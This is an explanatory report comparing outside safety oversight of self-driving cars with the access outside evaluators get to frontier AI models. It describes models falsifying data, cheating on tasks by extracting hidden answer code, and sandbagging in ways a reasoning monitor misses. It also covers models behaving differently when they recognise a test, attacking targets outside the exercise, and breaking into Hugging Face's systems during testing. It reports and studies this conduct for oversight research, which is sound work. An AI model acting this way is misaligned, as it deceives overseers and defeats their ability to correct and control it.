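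Claims data are partly outside the developer's control because the other party starts the claim. A cyclist who breaks a wrist in a collision with a Waymo car doesn't need the company's permission to seek compensation, and has a good reason to do so. A company that reports its own crashes can define them narrowly, but that doesn't stop other people from filing claims. Waymo still has considerable control because it supplies the mileage and its cameras often hold the best evidence of who was at fault.

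Claims measure blame more than danger, so they can't be read the same way as crash counts. A study of police-reported crashes over 7.1 million Waymo miles found a 55% reduction, or 80% for crashes with any injury, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The two studies cover different distances and periods, but part of the gap probably comes from crashes in which someone else hit a Waymo car. Claims may also miss incidents without a collision, such as a driverless car blocking a fire engine.

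A good record in Phoenix also says little about Minneapolis in January. Insurers commonly handle this sort of problem with a credibility weight, Z, a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how far they trust the existing record:

expected claims = Z × (claims implied by the record) + (1 − Z) × (claims implied by a benchmark)

Suppose human drivers in a new city would have 100 injury claims, and Waymo's record elsewhere implies 8. An insurer that gives Waymo's record a weight (Z) of 0.5 would price the policy for 54 claims and lower the price as local evidence came in. Choosing Z is difficult because no formula can determine how well driving in sunshine predicts driving in snow. The Swiss Re study is also ageing, as it covers 25.3 million miles, less than a tenth of what Waymo had driven by June 2026.

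An insurer that sees bad results can raise its price or refuse cover, which puts pressure on a company that has to be insured. The pressure is weaker on a rich company, which may be able to insure itself. California requires companies to show that they could pay $5 million in damages before they test on its roads, but it accepts self-insurance. Insurers also have no general duty to publish what they learn. The public saw the Swiss Re results because both Swiss Re and Waymo were willing to release them, and they might have been less willing if Waymo had done badly.

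### Crash reports to regulators

American law gives NHTSA some of the access that private evaluators have to negotiate. The agency's 2021 order on crash reports covers fully automated driving as well as driver assistance, and its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current reporting requirements. A company has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For fully automated systems, the company must also report a crash within five days if a vehicle needed towing, and must report many milder crashes monthly.

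The duty to report starts when a company hears of a crash from any source, including a news report or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't confirmed what happened, so it can't wait for its own investigation to clear it. The burden isn't heavy. The order applied to 106 companies in May 2026, and NHTSA expected about 9,600 reports and updates a year at two hours each, which is about ten people working full time for the whole industry.

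But the companies write the reports themselves, and Cruise left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. In 2026, some commenters asked NHTSA for independent verification. NHTSA declined, arguing that checks would delay the reports and that it already compares them with police reports, news stories and consumer complaints. It also declined to collect mileage, because the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons. This makes sense for a regulator that can demand mileage when it opens an investigation, but outside researchers can't demand it. NHTSA publishes the reports every month, without personal details or anything it accepts as confidential business information.

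State filings have sometimes supplied the missing mileage. California's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses driverless taxi services, collected it from both Waymo and Cruise. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used these figures to calculate 14.1 crashes per million miles for Waymo's driverless pilot service in San Francisco. Cruise had 58.6 in its pilot and 63.9 after it moved to full deployment, roughly four times Waymo's rate. Human Uber drivers had 15.5, though they probably report fewer of their minor collisions. The rates are based on few crashes, about 14 for Waymo and 44 for Cruise, and the two fleets may have driven on different streets and at different hours. Even so, outsiders could see a large difference between two competitors without requesting data from either company.

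NHTSA can follow up a bad report with an investigation, a recall or a fine. It can't withhold approval for an automated driving system, because the United States has no approval process for such systems. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors but not how driving software should behave.

In January 2025 NHTSA proposed bringing outside assessors into this system through AV STEP, a voluntary programme in which developers would submit independent assessments with their applications (NHTSA, 2025). It withdrew the plan in June 2026, concluding that few companies would join. Participants would have reported more data in return for possible exemptions from vehicle standards (Crowell & Moring, *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026), but industry groups said the reporting burden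 outweighed the benefit. Commenters also had concerns about the independent assessors. The National Safety Council, a safety charity, had wanted the programme to be compulsory instead of voluntary.

NHTSA now plans to define what driverless cars must be able to do and to write tests for those abilities. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg News that he wants the rules finished before President Trump's term ends. Congress is also considering bills that could create a national framework, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026). The crash-reporting order depends on NHTSA choosing to keep it. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* reported that the agency planned to propose a permanent rule in November 2025, but in May 2026 it was still only planning one. Consumer Reports, which tests products for buyers, argued in *CR Comments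 to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* that compulsory reporting remains essential.

California has more power over developers because they need a state permit to test or deploy driverless cars. Its DMV used that power in 2023 to suspend Cruise's permit. The state's April 2026 rules replace disengagement counts with reports that also cover events without a collision, such as a car stalling in traffic or braking violently. The state still relies on companies to record and classify these events.

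### Approval before sale

In the European Union, a manufacturer can't put a new type of vehicle on sale until a national authority has approved it. Regulation 2022/1426 extended this system to fully automated driving in 2022, at first only for small series of up to 1,500 cars of a type per year. The authority usually relies on a technical service, an outside testing body that it has designated for the work. The examination has several parts:

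- An audit of the safety management system, meaning the procedures by which the manufacturer finds hazards, controls them and learns from incidents.
- An assessment of the safety concept, which explains how the vehicle will stay safe when a sensor fails or another driver does something unexpected.
- Tests on a track and on public roads.
- A check that any simulator used as evidence gives realistic results.

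The manufacturer must also keep reporting on safety once the vehicles are in use.

In March 2026, for example, TÜV SÜD formally recommended the safety management system of Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driving technology, under this regulation, according to S&P Global's *TÜV SÜD issues formal recommendation for Mobileye safety management system* (2026). TÜV SÜD made only a recommendation because the authority decides whether to approve a vehicle. The authority also has to consider more than whether the management system is good.

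United Nations rules work in a similar way in the many countries that apply them, which do not include the United States. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane, protects trade secrets by letting assessors read the most confidential material without taking a copy away. The manufacturer hands over a formal set of documents but keeps its most confidential analysis, which it must open for inspection, for instance at its own engineering site. The UN forum that writes these rules has since drawn up a broader regulation for automated driving systems, based on a safety case, an audit of the management system, tests and monitoring in use.

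Approval puts far more pressure on a developer than a commissioned audit does. A manufacturer that refuses to show its documents can't sell the vehicle, so the evaluator doesn't depend on its voluntary cooperation. The public can find out that a vehicle has approval, but the reasoning and the detailed test results normally stay with the manufacturer, the technical service and the authority.

The usual criticism is that the manufacturer chooses the technical service and pays it. Manufacturers can also choose which country's authority to apply to, and approval in one EU country is valid in all of them. A strict inspector may therefore lose work to a lenient one. TÜV SÜD has some protection from this pressure. By Gatik's count, it has issued over 670,000 certifications across many industries, so losing one carmaker wouldn't ruin it. It also risks losing its designation if it does poor work.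 But the system will still become more lenient, even without corrupt inspectors, if customers prefer the bodies that interpret unclear rules in their favour.

Volkswagen's diesel scandal showed that official checks can fail badly. The company sold about 11 million cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust during it. Regulators in Europe and the United States had approved these cars. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem in 2014 by measuring exhaust from ordinary cars on ordinary roads. The European Commission then proposed cutting carmakers' direct payments to technical services, the organisations that test their cars. The EU's reformed rules brought in more checks on cars already on sale and fines of up to €30,000 per vehicle, but manufacturers still pay for their own approval tests.

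### Testing cars from ordinary dealers

An organisation that buys a car can test it without asking the manufacturer. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, does this with crash tests and increasingly with driver assistance. In March 2024 it rated 14 partly automated systems on how well they keep the driver attentive and prevent misuse, and found 11 poor and only one acceptable. Manufacturers did not have to hand over any software and could not stop IIHS from publishing the ratings.

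Euro NCAP, whose members include European governments, motoring clubs and insurers, has graded driver-assistance systems since 2020. It is less independent of the industry than IIHS because manufacturers can pay for tests of their own models. To reduce the risk of testing specially prepared cars, Euro NCAP buys cars anonymously or picks them at random from those the manufacturer has built.

Neither organisation can ban a car. A poor rating puts pressure on manufacturers because buyers may choose another model. This has worked well for crash protection, partly because a star rating is easy to advertise. It works less well if buyers don't care about the result.

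Like other black-box tests, these often can't reveal why a system performs badly. Manufacturers also learn what the tests contain. In 2012, IIHS introduced a demanding crash test in which a barrier hits the front corner on the driver's side, and carmakers strengthened that corner. When IIHS tried the same crash on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, only one performed equally well. Driving software would be even easier to tailor to a test, because the manufacturer can change it overnight without touching the car. An update can also make a recent rating out of date.

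This approach doesn't work for robotaxis, because the operator owns the cars and doesn't sell them. An outsider can book a ride and note what happens, but a passenger sees only the situations that arise in traffic, and can't send a dummy child into the road ten times to see whether the car stops. Following the cars or filming them from the air has the same limitation. IIHS itself had to rely on federal crash reports for its study of robotaxis. A regulator could solve the problem by requiring operators to lend vehicles to an outside tester as a condition of their permits.

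### What the lasting checks have in common

The table separates crash reporting from type approval, since they give outsiders very different access.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | What the evaluator sees | What the public sees | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned audit | Developer | Developer | Policies, staff and sites, as agreed | Usually the developer's summary | The developer decides |
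| Insurance claims | Insurer; in the Swiss Re study, both companies supplied staff | Insurer and developer, by agreement | Claims and mileage | Totals, if both agree | Higher premiums or no cover |
| US crash reporting | Taxpayers; companies bear the cost of reporting | The law names NHTSA | Reports that companies write, and more in an investigation | Redacted reports | Investigation, recall or fine |
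| EU and UN type approval | Manufacturer | Manufacturer, from a designated list | Safety management, confidential analysis and tests | Little beyond the approval | No approval, so no sale |
| Tests of purchased cars | Insurers, governments and motoring clubs; sometimes manufacturers | The evaluator chooses itself | The finished car | Ratings and test methods | A poor rating, and perhaps lost sales |

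Most of these arrangements depend on access that the developer can't easily take away. NHTSA and the approval authorities have a legal right to information, insurers get claims from people whom the developer doesn't control, and IIHS can buy cars from dealerships. Commissioned audits lack this protection. They last because developers find them useful, and a developer that no longer did could easily end them.

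Having a customer other than the developer also helps an outside check last. In the table, insurers appear both as users of claims data and as the main funders of IIHS. Trustworthy AI had an insurer among its users but never had industry-wide funding from insurers.

Legal access hasn't led to much publication. Technical services can read a manufacturer's confidential analysis but can't share it, while IIHS can publish everything it finds but has examined cars only from the outside. NHTSA comes closest to doing both. It can demand internal records during an investigation and publish much of what it learns, but federal law requires it to withhold confidential business information, and it uses its strongest powers mainly after something has gone wrong on the road.

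## What access outside evaluators of frontier AI receive

Outside evaluators can't buy an AI model before its release, so anyone who wants to test it by then has to ask the developer for access. Until mid-2026, developers usually gave this access voluntarily, letting an outside group send prompts to a nearly finished model through a programming interface (API) for a few days or weeks before releasing it.

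### A pre-release test and its terms

OpenAI gave METR fairly generous access by these standards when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning, all through the API. OpenAI also sent a guide to setting up Codex, its coding agent, and updated answers to a questionnaire (METR, 2026).

Evaluators can't check most of these answers. In November 2025, before releasing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI told METR that it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning and knew of no evidence that contradicted METR's main results. METR assumed these statements were true and relied on them when it concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement on GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), answers to a similar list had raised its confidence in the GPT-5 results. The added confidence seems reasonable,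 since a company has more to lose from a false written statement than from silence.

The contracts also limit publication. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes contract terms that require evaluators to get written approval before they publish. Under these terms, a model's outputs are confidential if that version is not public when the evaluator wants to publish. Outputs from a launched version are therefore no longer confidential, but those from an early checkpoint or a version without safeguards may remain confidential because these versions may never be released.

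METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review its report only for confidential information, and the review changed none of METR's conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says payment never depends on the results. METR declines payment for this work but accepts free use of the models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

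### How long evaluators get

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects published test durations up to April 2026. An AI model did most of the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so the figures need some checking. The last row of the table comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is the safety report a developer publishes with a model.

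| Model and release date | Evaluator | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
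| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |

The figures that can be checked match the available evidence. METR confirms that it received GPT-5 four weeks before release, which is consistent with three weeks of work. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April, which is eight days including both dates. The two figures for o3 may agree, since 15 working days are three weeks.

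METR's dated record of its "two-week" test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows that the main results came from at most the last week. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November and a second one on 7 November, and learned on 11 November that the second was the final version. On 12 November OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that version's results and that METR should ideally run its tests again. METR sent OpenAI a draft on 14 November, two days after the warning, and published on 19 November.

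The table can't establish a trend, because it leaves out tests with no published duration and mixes evaluators with different methods. METR's testing windows grew from six days to three weeks and then shrank. But in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), some testers complained of getting days instead of weeks and said that evaluators often share a single connection with a usage cap.

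### Three proposed levels of access

In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed three Access Levels (AL1 to AL3), partly to define the "appropriate" access that the European Code of Practice for AI developers calls for. Each level combines access to the model, information about it, and time to evaluate it.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Prompts and answers, reasoning traces, earlier checkpoints, a version without refusals, and the ability to switch off safety filters | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, output probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, and the filters' responses | Activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator defines, and direct access to the filters |
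| Information | The developer's standing instructions to the model, broad topics in the training data, statements about internal tests, and how well the safeguards perform | How the developer ran its internal tests, and how it configured the model's tools | A detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, and rules on employee access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | The same | More than 20 business days |
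| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Release decisions that depend on the results |

AL1 lets an evaluator find out what the model can do once it stops refusing. AL2 includes output probabilities, which let the evaluator learn more from a short test. On a multiple-choice question, for example, the evaluator can read the model's probability for each answer instead of asking the question hundreds of times. AL3 also lets the evaluator examine the model's internal workings and see enough of the developer's records to check the developer's claims.

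Charnock and colleagues thought that developers could already offer AL2, but knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Many tests fall short even of AL1 because they are shorter than the 20 business days it requires. In miclchen's compilation, the only recent window that long is the four weeks between METR's first access to GPT-5 and the model's release. Some access meets only part of a level's requirements. Apollo Research, for example, could read GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, as AL1 requires, but had only three days.

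### What shallow tests miss

**Safeguards can hide what a model can do.** OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Astra scored 63%, compared with 80% for experts. But it had refused or only partly answered many of the questions, and its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted all of those as correct. Its true score is somewhere between 63% and 90%, so an outsider with only the public version couldn't tell whether it had matched the experts. Testing a version without refusals would narrow that range considerably.

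In a simulated research task run by Apollo Research, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it was being evaluated in 41% of samples at one high effort setting and 51% at the highest. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. Apollo had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it compared Astra's awareness of being evaluated with that of GPT-5.5, an older model.

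A model that recognises a test could also look worse than it is. AISI found that Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs of simulated cybersecurity challenges. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake. If it attacks outsiders only when it correctly recognises a simulation, those 60 runs are weaker evidence of how it would behave on the real internet. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the system card.

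Reading the model's reasoning helps with both problems, but it is becoming less reliable. OpenAI told its models to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. An evaluator who finds nothing suspicious in a model's reasoning therefore can't safely rule out deliberate underperformance, although this result doesn't show that Astra underperforms without being told to.

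**The model may cheat.** METR's main measure is the "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task would take a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, for instance, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with such runs:

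- If they counted as failures, it was about 11 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- If METR discarded them, it was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- If they counted as successes, it was more than 270 hours, beyond what the tasks can reliably measure.

METR considered none of these figures robust, so it relied partly on the long-term trend and partly on test scores supplied by OpenAI to judge that the model was not far ahead of others.

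**Evaluators may lack the time or money to find out what a model can do.** When AISI gave models ten times the computing budget in simulated network attacks, their performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget. A test with too small a budget can therefore underestimate a model's abilities. New tests also take time to build. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder cybersecurity test would require buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

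**AI models may cause harm before release.** A company can use a model internally for weeks before outsiders see it. In its risk estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had an equally capable model 60 days earlier. In July 2026, during pre-release safety testing, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argued that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", since a misaligned model could do damage during training or internal tests.

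METR's June report had described a related problem. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed it and told METR. If a later model shows much less misbehaviour, it may have improved or may have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that evaluators can't distinguish the two with a traditional pre-release test, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems. It has since proposed ways to assess how developers use AI internally, and some of the agreements of autumn 2026 place evaluators inside the companies.

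### The case for white-box access

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026) argues that evaluators should now assume that models recognise tests and that this affects the results. Its best evidence comes from an experiment with OpenAI in which researchers edited the o3 model's reasoning as it worked. Removing remarks about being tested raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such remarks lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, this is much stronger evidence than a correlation between mentioning a test and behaving well.

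A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic studied this in Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. The model's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 0.8% of cases, but its activations showed signs of it in 6.5%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to this awareness in two models, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

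Apollo drew three recommendations from this work:

- Evaluators should get at least the raw reasoning, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, and activations.
- If a developer can suppress a model's awareness of being tested, outside evaluators should be able to do the same.
- Outsiders should get the same kinds of access as the developer's own evaluators, unless the developer can show that they don't need it or that an alternative works as well.

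Apollo would benefit from all three recommendations, but its evidence supports some kinds of access better than others. The o3 experiment required a way to edit reasoning, which a developer could offer through an API without revealing any activations. The case for access to activations rests on Anthropic's measurements, and nobody has an independent record of when a model truly recognised a test, so the 6.5% could be too high or too low. The third recommendation is probably the strongest, because a developer that relies on its own tool for safety claims can't easily argue that the tool is useless to someone checking those claims, though it can still object on security grounds.

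### How much deeper access is worth

Greater access helps some audits much more than others. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho tried to measure how far an auditor could make up for limited access with more data or computing power.

The researchers simulated an auditor by training a small neural network, called a probe, to carry out an audit. They varied how much of the target model the probe could see, how many queries it could make, and how large the probe was. Access ranged from the model's answer alone, to its output probabilities or scores, to its hidden layers, which are the intermediate stages of its calculation. The researchers ran every combination 64 times. If a probe with shallow access and many queries performed as well as one with deep access and few queries, then more queries could make up for shallower access.

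In the first audit, the probe estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people. This gap is

Δ = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0|

The researchers used 1,650 small yes-or-no classifiers. Extra queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

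A simple count shows why queries matter so much here. Suppose a model approves 60% of one group and 50% of the other, and an auditor sends 50 queries for each. The estimated gap will typically be off by

√(0.6 × 0.4/50 + 0.5 × 0.5/50) ≈ 0.10

which is as large as the gap itself. Four times as many queries would halve the error. The gap concerns only the model's outputs, so a look inside adds little.

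The second audit, which gave the opposite result, tested whether a probe could detect a dishonest developer sometimes answering a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by the chance that it would rate a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfection 1. With only the yes-or-no answer, the probe stayed at about 0.5, however many queries it made. On average, access to the model's raw output score added 0.08, the last hidden layer another 0.06 and the first hidden layer another 0.05. This matters for any test through an API, because the evaluator has to trust that the developer's server is running the promised model and returning its real answers.

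The third audit was the closest to frontier AI. It tested how well the probe detected lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to one hidden layer raised the probe's score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 example conversations and no hidden layers, and 0.92 with 100 conversations and one hidden layer, so thirty times as much data did not quite make up for the missing layer. With 3,000 conversations and one hidden layer, it scored 0.98.

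The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on. With the most data and full access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, two models' scores fell to about 0.5, no better than guessing, and more access made the results worse. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had learned details of the training examples instead of general signs of lying. This weakens the argument for activations, since an evaluator looking for deception in a new model won't have examples of that model lying without being told to.

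Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify access, data and computing power together. Charnock and colleagues had argued that deeper access could partly make up for a short test, but that different kinds of access generally can't replace each other. The experiments suggest that whether one can make up for another depends on the task, which is a good reason to be wary of applying a single rule to all evaluations.

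The exact trade-offs between compute and access in these audits shouldn't be applied to frontier models. The first two audits used tiny models with five inputs, "compute" meant the size of the probe, and the charts show the best of the 64 runs. None of the audits measured a dangerous ability or tested what fine-tuning adds. The experiments therefore can't show how many extra days of black-box testing would replace access to activations.

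### What developers want from outside tests

Developers have published their own views on good outside testing. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026), OpenAI asks evaluators to state which of three claims they are testing: that a model has an ability, that its safeguards work, or that it does better than another model. Each claim requires a different harness, the software that gives a model its tools and memory and lets it retry failed steps. Evaluators should use the strongest credible harness to find out what a model can do, but when comparing models they should usually use the same harness for each.

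OpenAI also wants reports to explain how evaluators checked for cheating, refusals, broken questions, deliberate underperformance and questions the model had already seen. These problems can distort results. When METR excluded cheating from its test of GPT-5.4, for example, the time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6.

OpenAI asks evaluators of its models to run at least a baseline test in its Codex harness. METR's results show why evaluators also need the freedom to use other harnesses. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at less than an hour in Codex and 2 hours 42 minutes in its own harness, though it could not use exactly the same tasks for both.

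The guidance sets higher expectations for evaluators than for developers. OpenAI says it shares advice on getting the best performance from its models and provides reasoning traces when an evaluator needs them to look for deception. But it sets no minimum testing time and doesn't promise access to activations.

Some outside assessors don't run their own tests. The Frontier Model Forum also counts it as outside assessment to check a developer's tests or add capacity the developer lacks. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss, a model whose weights it published, to see how dangerous a criminal could make it. Few outsiders had the resources to repeat this, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results over several weeks. It changed the work in response to some of their recommendations.

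An outsider who only adds to a developer's capacity may improve safety, but is a supplier, like the firms that sell simulators to carmakers. Readers need to know what an assessor did, because "external experts took part" could describe any of this work.

The Forum also says that assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary". This is normal security practice, but it works best when everyone knows in advance what the assessor is looking for. An evaluator searching for an unknown problem can't list the documents that would reveal it. Under the Forum's approach, the developer decides when to bring in assessors and how deeply they look, so it also decides what information is necessary.

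### Access for government institutes

Government testers sometimes see more than private ones. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, several versions of their safety filters and details of how the safeguards work, including known weaknesses. This access lets the testers attack specific weak points instead of guessing where they are.

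Government evaluators don't necessarily get more time. AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, and CAISI had a one-week window for Claude Opus 4.5, including at least two or three days to attack the model. AISI also had too little time to finish testing how easily people could monitor Astra when it acts on its own. In long simulated cyberattacks, the version of the API that ordinary customers use omitted up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning.

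Other public authorities may get no access. The European Commission met Anthropic at least three times in spring 2026 without obtaining access to Claude Mythos Preview, R&D World reported, citing the New York Times.

### Staying on a developer's good side

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He attributed the short testing windows, limited connections and expensive tests to this dependence. An evaluator that demands more testing time or publishes a damaging report risks not being invited to test the next model. The developer can usually find another evaluator, and it is the only source of access to its unreleased models.

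Evaluators that depend on a developer for access can still criticize it publicly. Anthropic shared non-public material with METR for METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR publicly concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. Anthropic nevertheless worked with METR again on Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026.

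One good example can't show how often evaluators are this independent. Outsiders won't hear about a criticism that an evaluator decided not to make, or a test that a developer quietly gave to someone else. Evaluators can still test a model without permission once it is public. METR has done this with the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, but by then the developers had already decided to release them.

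## Evaluators working inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator whose staff work inside an AI developer, with access to its internal systems and people. They can follow a model through training, read records of how employees use it and ask engineers to explain their decisions. Outsiders who test a nearly finished model through an API see almost none of this. Anthropic and OpenAI both began hosting embedded evaluators in autumn 2026, on quite different terms.

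Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the Hugging Face break-in to argue for placing evaluators inside AI companies. According to Apollo, tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught that problem because it arose much earlier in development, when a misaligned model could also run copies of itself without permission or tamper with its successor's training. Other risks depend on how the company behaves, such as whether it monitors the model everywhere staff use it and how staff respond to alarms.

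Apollo has a stake in this argument because it does this kind of work and would like to do more, but its point about company behaviour is hard to dispute. No test of a Cruise car could have revealed that the company would file a federal report without mentioning that the car had dragged a pedestrian.

### The pledges of September 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded evaluators in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, after details of the Hugging Face break-in had shaken the field. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems too, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also called for embedding outside organisations. An executive's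 endorsement commits a company to little until the company names an evaluator and sets terms. Anthropic and OpenAI have since done both.

Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In it, companies pledged to partner with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). That is a much weaker promise than Altman's, since a company could arguably keep it by hiring a firm to review a single document. When OpenAI announced its programme in November, it presented it as meeting its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge.

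OpenAI had already signalled a narrower approach on 22 September, ten days after the pledge, in a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside safety experts. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, describes a plan built around safety claims, which are specific statements about a model that evidence can test and that together make up a safety case. OpenAI wanted assessors to check:

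- whether the evidence supports the safety case, and whether staff followed its conditions
- whether training rewards deception, cheating or getting around restrictions
- whether safeguards withstand attempts to get past them, using grey-box access
- how AI agents interact with access controls and sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them.

OpenAI also wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them, and the option of requesting redactions.

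This list is sensible, but it starts from what OpenAI says about its models. An evaluator testing a particular claim can reasonably be given only the records relevant to it, while one with an employee's access can also find problems that nobody has made a claim about. Much of the later argument about OpenAI's programme is about whether evaluators are there to test the company's claims or to find other problems.

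### The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions

On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and people from METR, Transluce and SecureBio, all signing in a personal capacity. They called on every frontier developer to embed evaluators and set out five minimum conditions:

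1. Evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control. A developer should not own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and their pay should not depend on what they find.
2. Each developer should take in several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other or with its employees.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and should be able to speak directly to the developer's board. The developer may redact a report only through a time-limited process, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
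4. Developers should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings. Evaluators need protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that will continue after a critical report.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the developer's own highly privileged employees, apart from sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. This includes the systems, tools and offices that senior staff use for similar risk assessments, and private conversations with employees.

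These conditions go well beyond what outside evaluators usually got before. The third still leaves a large gap, because much of what an AI developer keeps secret about training could count as intellectual property. A company could redact most of the evidence in a report and plausibly claim to have met the condition. The word "critical" is the main limit on such redactions, and the letter names nobody to decide what is critical.

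The signatories described their list as incomplete and wanted such terms to become standard and enforceable. They pointed to AEF-1, the Forum's standard for evaluators' working conditions, which METR, Transluce and SecureBio have begun to use. Transluce will follow AEF-1 when it documents the conditions of its work at OpenAI, which should make its assessment easier to compare with later ones.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

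Anthropic was the first to act, announcing a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on the day of the open letter. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards and assess the models' alignment. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and that many details were still undecided.

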